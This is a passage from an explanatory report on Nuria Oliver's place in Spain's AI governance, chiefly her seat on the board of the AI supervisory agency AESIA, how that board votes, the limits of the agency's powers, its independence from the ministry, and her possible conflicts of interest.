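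By then the ministry had a second council, the International Advisory Council, which drew on experts with international careers. Its order of June 2024, published in the official gazette (BOE), provided for 5 to 12 expert members, making it smaller than its predecessor, and again barred anyone who worked for the ministry or had a contract with it. The council first met in Madrid on 20 and 21 June. The 2020 council had been tied to ENIA and its later versions, while the new council's tasks included advising on the start of AESIA's work (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2024). The same ministry's *El Gobierno reúne a su Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) lists the topics for the new council's second meeting as technological sovereignty, algorithmic transparency,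 European regulation and competitiveness.

Oliver could have spoken on all four, but she probably does not sit on the International Advisory Council. Her 2025 CV does not mention it. That omission is better evidence here than it is for older bodies, because the CV lists her current roles in detail, down to the social council of UNED, Spain's distance-learning university.

In April 2026, some of the earlier council's experts joined a committee attached to AESIA. Gobierno de España's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026) lists 27 members, including Torras, Herrera, Gómez and Alonso Betanzos. Unions, employers and consumer groups also have seats, whereas the 2020 order provided only for individual experts. Oliver is not on this committee, but she already had a seat on AESIA's board.

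## Oliver's seat on the board of Spain's AI supervisory agency

In December 2023 Oliver joined the Governing Council of AESIA, the agency that supervises AI in Spain. It is her only documented national role with a vote on what a public body does. But she has only one of the nine votes, and the digital ministry has enough to decide almost anything without her.

### What AESIA does

AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, through its secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI. The government approved the agency's statute, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), almost ten months before the EU adopted the AI Act. Until the European rules took effect, AESIA was to supervise companies on a voluntary basis, using quality seals.

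According to AESIA's *Información Institucional*, the agency supervises AI systems, which includes inspecting them and penalising breaches of the AI Act. It also advises companies, institutions and citizens, and promotes good practice. By December 2025 the public had sent it more than 500 queries, and its staff was about to reach 55, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025).

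### How far its powers reach

It is doubtful that AESIA can fine anyone yet. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (September 2026) reported that the agency had had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. The AI Act's rules on penalties did take effect that month, and they cap fines for the worst breaches at €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

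The government's bill to adapt Spanish law to the AI Act, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), explains that only a law can define infringements, grade the penalties and decide who may impose them. By that reasoning, AESIA has the job of punishing breaches but lacks the Spanish law it needs to do so, because its statute is a decree.

The cabinet sent the bill to parliament on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026), and a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados received it in June. In August the Congreso published a dossier of background material on the bill. El Plural's claim is too strong unless parliament passed the bill that autumn.

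The bill would also name the authorities that supervise AI in Spain, which the AI Act required member states to do by August 2025. It divides the work among many bodies:

| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AESIA | AI in critical infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services; some banned practices, such as social scoring; the duty to be open about the use of AI; whatever no other authority covers |
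| Data protection authorities | Most biometric identification; migration and border control |
| General Council of the Judiciary | AI in policing and the courts |
| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms they oversee |
| Insurance directorate | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product regulators | AI in products they already regulate, such as machinery |

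The bill does not cover breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because the European Commission supervises those models. La Moncloa's slide presentation *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026) calls AESIA the "árbitro" (referee) among the sector authorities. AESIA, which has only a few dozen employees, would receive complaints on behalf of all of them, publish their penalties and take over from any product regulator that reported lacking the means to do the job.

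Companies could halve a fine by admitting responsibility and paying early. AESIA could not fine public bodies, only declare that they had broken the rules, issue a warning and order them to put things right.

### What the Governing Council decides

The Governing Council oversees the agency. It drafts the budget and approves the accounts and the annual report, in which it must record any shortcomings it has found. It approves the agency's agreements with other organisations, sets the criteria for hiring staff and can set up working groups of independent experts. It must meet at least once every six months.

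The board's most important power is to appoint and dismiss the director, but it can do so only when AESIA's president, who is always the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, proposes it. The board can therefore reject a candidate, but it cannot nominate its own or remove a director the president wants to keep.

The statute does not list inspections or fines among the board's functions. Any function the statute does not expressly give to another body falls to the director, who also runs the agency day to day. Oliver's seat therefore gives her a say in who works at AESIA and what resources they have, but probably not in whether AESIA fines a particular company.

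The board was supposed to choose a director at its first session, due by early December 2023, but the first director, Ignasi Belda, did not take office until June 2024. On 18 December 2025 the board appointed Alberto Gago to succeed him from 7 January. The members who attended voted unanimously, according to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026), which does not name them. If Oliver attended as a member, she voted for Gago.

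### How Oliver got the seat and whether she still holds it

The statute reserves one seat for an AI expert who represents the "ecosystem", roughly the people and organisations that work on AI. The minister appoints this person, who must be jointly proposed by the AI Advisory Council and a standing committee on the digitalisation of the economy, the administration and the public.

When the secretariat of state announced the first board, eSmartCity reported that the two bodies had selected Oliver. The announcement is much stronger evidence for her appointment than any for her supposed roles in the 2019 and 2020 strategies. It also described her as director of ELLIS Alicante and author of *Inteligencia artificial, naturalmente*, so the ministry knew about her other work when it appointed her.

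The procedure gave people outside the ministry a say, but not a very independent one. The minister chaired the AI Advisory Council, the standing committee belonged to the ministry, and the minister also made the final decision. It is unknown how the two bodies reached their choice or whether they considered anyone else.

Whether Oliver still holds the seat is harder to confirm. AESIA (2025) reported that the board had six ministry representatives, one AI expert and the director when it first met in A Coruña in February 2025, but it did not name the expert. No later list of members has been found, nor any notice that she resigned or was replaced.

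Oliver probably still holds the seat. The statute sets no term for the expert, so her appointment does not expire automatically. Replacing her would also be awkward, because the statute requires two bodies to propose the expert jointly, and one of them, the AI Advisory Council, seems to have stopped operating.

### What one vote can do

The nine votes belong to:

- the secretary of state, who chairs the board and breaks ties
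- the director
- four representatives of the digital ministry
- one representative of the finance ministry
- one representative of the industry ministry
- the outside expert

The board decides by a majority of the members present or represented. If all nine vote, a majority is five, so the secretary of state and the ministry's four representatives can pass a decision without the votes of Oliver, the director or the other two ministries.

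Oliver would need four allies to outvote the secretary of state at a full meeting. Two could come from the finance and industry ministries. The other two would have to come from among the digital ministry's own representatives and the director, who answers to the secretary of state. If Oliver sided with the secretary of state, her vote would never change the result, because the secretary of state already wins a tie among the other eight members.

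Oliver's vote could count for more at a poorly attended meeting. The board can meet with just the president and four other members, and three votes are then enough to pass a decision. But absent members can have someone represent them, so the ministry can easily avoid losing a vote because of absences.

Oliver can't block anything on her own, because no decision requires unanimity and the board can meet without her. She also can't call a meeting alone, since that takes a request from four members, which is half of the board excluding the president. She can argue, vote against a proposal and put her reasons on record, as Spain's general law on public bodies allows. The statute requires board members to be discreet about what they learn there, which makes it harder for her to take a dispute to the press.

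Her influence therefore depends on whether the officials listen to her. She is the only member who must be an AI expert and does not serve as an official, so they might well defer to her on hiring criteria or on which specialists to consult. Without the minutes, nobody outside the board can tell whether they have.

In August 2024 AESIA planned a larger board, on which Oliver would have had one of 14 votes. Its *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) lists representatives of five more ministries, including health and the interior. The secretary of state would also have named the expert without a proposal from anyone else. The board that met six months later still had the smaller membership set by the statute.

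### What she has said about supervising AI

Oliver does not seem to have said anything publicly about AESIA when she joined its board or since. Her views on what such an agency should do have to be inferred from what she has said about AI more generally, mostly before the agency existed.

In her September 2019 lecture, Oliver asked for a coordinating body, not an independent supervisor. But a supervisor could apply several of her FATEN principles. The AI Act has since turned one of her demands, that people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, into a legal duty, which AESIA would enforce under the bill.

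Her remarks there about opaque algorithms also bear on the expertise an agency needs, though she did not discuss how to staff one. An inspector with the right to demand documents can deal with an owner's secrecy, but an agency also needs specialists who can test systems so complex that even their makers don't fully understand how they work.

She has been no more specific about how regulation and innovation relate. The write-up of her April 2023 talk includes criticism of European rules, but it may have come from another guest. In her 2025 article for Telefónica's foundation, she argues only in general terms for controlling AI's risks. Neither text makes clear how strict she thinks an agency should be with a company that breaks the rules.

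Oliver's most practical work on AI rules was for the EU's Code of Practice and concerned general-purpose models. AESIA will not supervise those models, but experience of what developers can reasonably disclose would be useful to any supervisor.

### Whether AESIA is independent enough

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". AESIA's statute provides that the agency will act with full autonomy, but defines autonomy as the ability to manage the resources it has. It also provides for "technical independence", based on the staff's skills and professional ethics. Neither provision prevents a minister from giving the agency instructions.

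Other parts of the statute make such instructions easy to give. The director answers to the secretary of state and must follow guidelines set by the ministry. The secretary of state can also issue directives to the agency, and runs the department that makes the government's AI policy. A secretary of state who wants Spanish companies to adopt AI quickly has an obvious reason to prefer lenient supervision.

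The change of director shows how close the agency is to the ministry. Gago had spent four years advising the secretariat of state and then ran one of its offices. He knew the subject well because he had worked on AESIA's creation and the AI Act negotiations. But his former superior proposed him for the post. Belda had served only about a year and a half, although AESIA's 2024 plan gave directors a five-year term. The ministry praised Belda's work and described the change as the start of a new stage.

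The board's make-up is also a problem because public bodies use AI, so officials on the board could end up overseeing an agency that is investigating their own departments. Carlos Escudero, one of the first members, managed the social security system's computers, and programs that help decide who gets a benefit are the kind of system AESIA would have to examine.

The arrangement has a reasonable defence. The AI Act lets each country choose its own authorities, and a state agency under a ministry can still judge individual cases impartially, particularly if its board does not decide them. Ministries also know how their sectors use AI. Spain had an agency running early because the government did not wait for the final European text. Belda emphasised this in MAPFRE Global Risks' interview *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (January 2026), arguing that Spain was designing AI governance in Europe.

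But the government has more or less conceded the point in its bill. The AI Act requires specially independent authorities for AI in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes. The government gave the first three to the data protection authorities and the judiciary's governing council, citing this requirement. It chose AESIA for systems designed to influence elections, but only once new rules on the agency's legal status take effect.

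Those rules would answer most of the objections. They would guarantee AESIA full independence ("plena independencia") and forbid anyone to give it instructions when it inspects or punishes. They would also set fixed terms for its senior managers and limit the grounds for dismissing them. The timetable is the weak point, because the government promises in the bill's introduction to adapt the agency within six months, but the provision itself only obliges it to start the process in that time. The government could also still choose from several types of public body, some more independent than others.

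ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (June 2026) reported that Spain's highest data protection authority was also worried about the bill and wanted society to be vigilant. The warning was about the law as a whole, and not necessarily about who sits on AESIA's board.

Oliver's presence on the board does little to settle the argument about the agency's independence. As an outsider, she can ask awkward questions, but one independent member out of nine does not make the agency independent. If the reform goes ahead, it may also change the board, including the expert's seat.

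### Her institute and the rules on conflicts of interest

ELLIS Alicante receives public money and works on a university chair funded under ENIA, a strategy of the ministry that controls AESIA. Oliver therefore helps oversee an agency whose president belongs to a ministry that can fund her field.

AESIA's director may not hold any other job, paid or unpaid. The statute's rules on the board's membership do not place this restriction on the outside expert. They also allow people who have contracts with the ministry, whom the orders for the two advisory councils excluded. A strict ban would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the seat, which is to bring in someone who works in AI, because such people in Spain often depend on public grants.

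The general law on public bodies, which applies to AESIA, covers the clearest conflicts of interest. Members must stay out of a decision if they have a personal interest in it or run an organisation that does. AESIA can help to carry out AI programmes and manage funds, and the board approves its agreements. If the board considered an agreement with ELLIS Alicante, Oliver would have to stay out of the decision.

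The case of Banco Sabadell is less clear. The bank's foundation is one of the main private funders of Oliver's institute. Under the bill, AESIA would supervise the AI that banks use to choose job applicants, but not the AI they use for credit scoring. The board does not seem to decide individual cases, so Oliver would have little chance to favour a funder.

The rules do not address the possibility that a board member whose institute may apply for public money might hesitate to oppose the secretary of state in a vote unrelated to that money. There is no sign that this has happened, and Oliver's institute has other sources of income. This weakness in the design of the seat would affect almost any Spanish researcher who held it.

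### The Ideas Laboratory

AESIA also has a forum for outside experts, the Ideas Laboratory. The agency's 2024 plan included it as a way to encourage a national debate about the limits of AI. The digital minister, Óscar López, presented it in A Coruña on 9 April 2026. The Laboratory's four subjects for its first year are the effect of AI on women's image and dignity, disinformation, the safety of children online, and work (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *La AESIA crea su Laboratorio de Ideas* (2026)).

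The laboratory's management consists of officials and representatives of public bodies, led by the secretary of state and Gago. One of them, Aleida Alcaide, was also among the first members of the Governing Council. Some of the AI Advisory Council's former experts joined the advisory committee, which is much more varied than AESIA's board. Its chair, Senén Barro, is one of its nine academics, according to the list from Gobierno de España. Lorenzo Cotino holds the data protection agency's seat.

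The committee met in Madrid on 30 June to review the work of its first two groups, on women and on disinformation, and set up two more, on minors and on the labour market. By then the laboratory had also held meetings in several cities, where secondary school students, women's associations and older people made proposals and learned the basics of AI (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo* (2026)).

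Oliver is not on the management or the advisory committee, and the ministry did not mention her in its announcements of the launch or the June meeting. She could be contributing to one of the working groups, whose members the ministry did not name, but there is no evidence that she is. The committee can discuss the social questions she has written about for years, such as manipulation by algorithms, and propose measures, but it has no vote on AESIA's budget or director.
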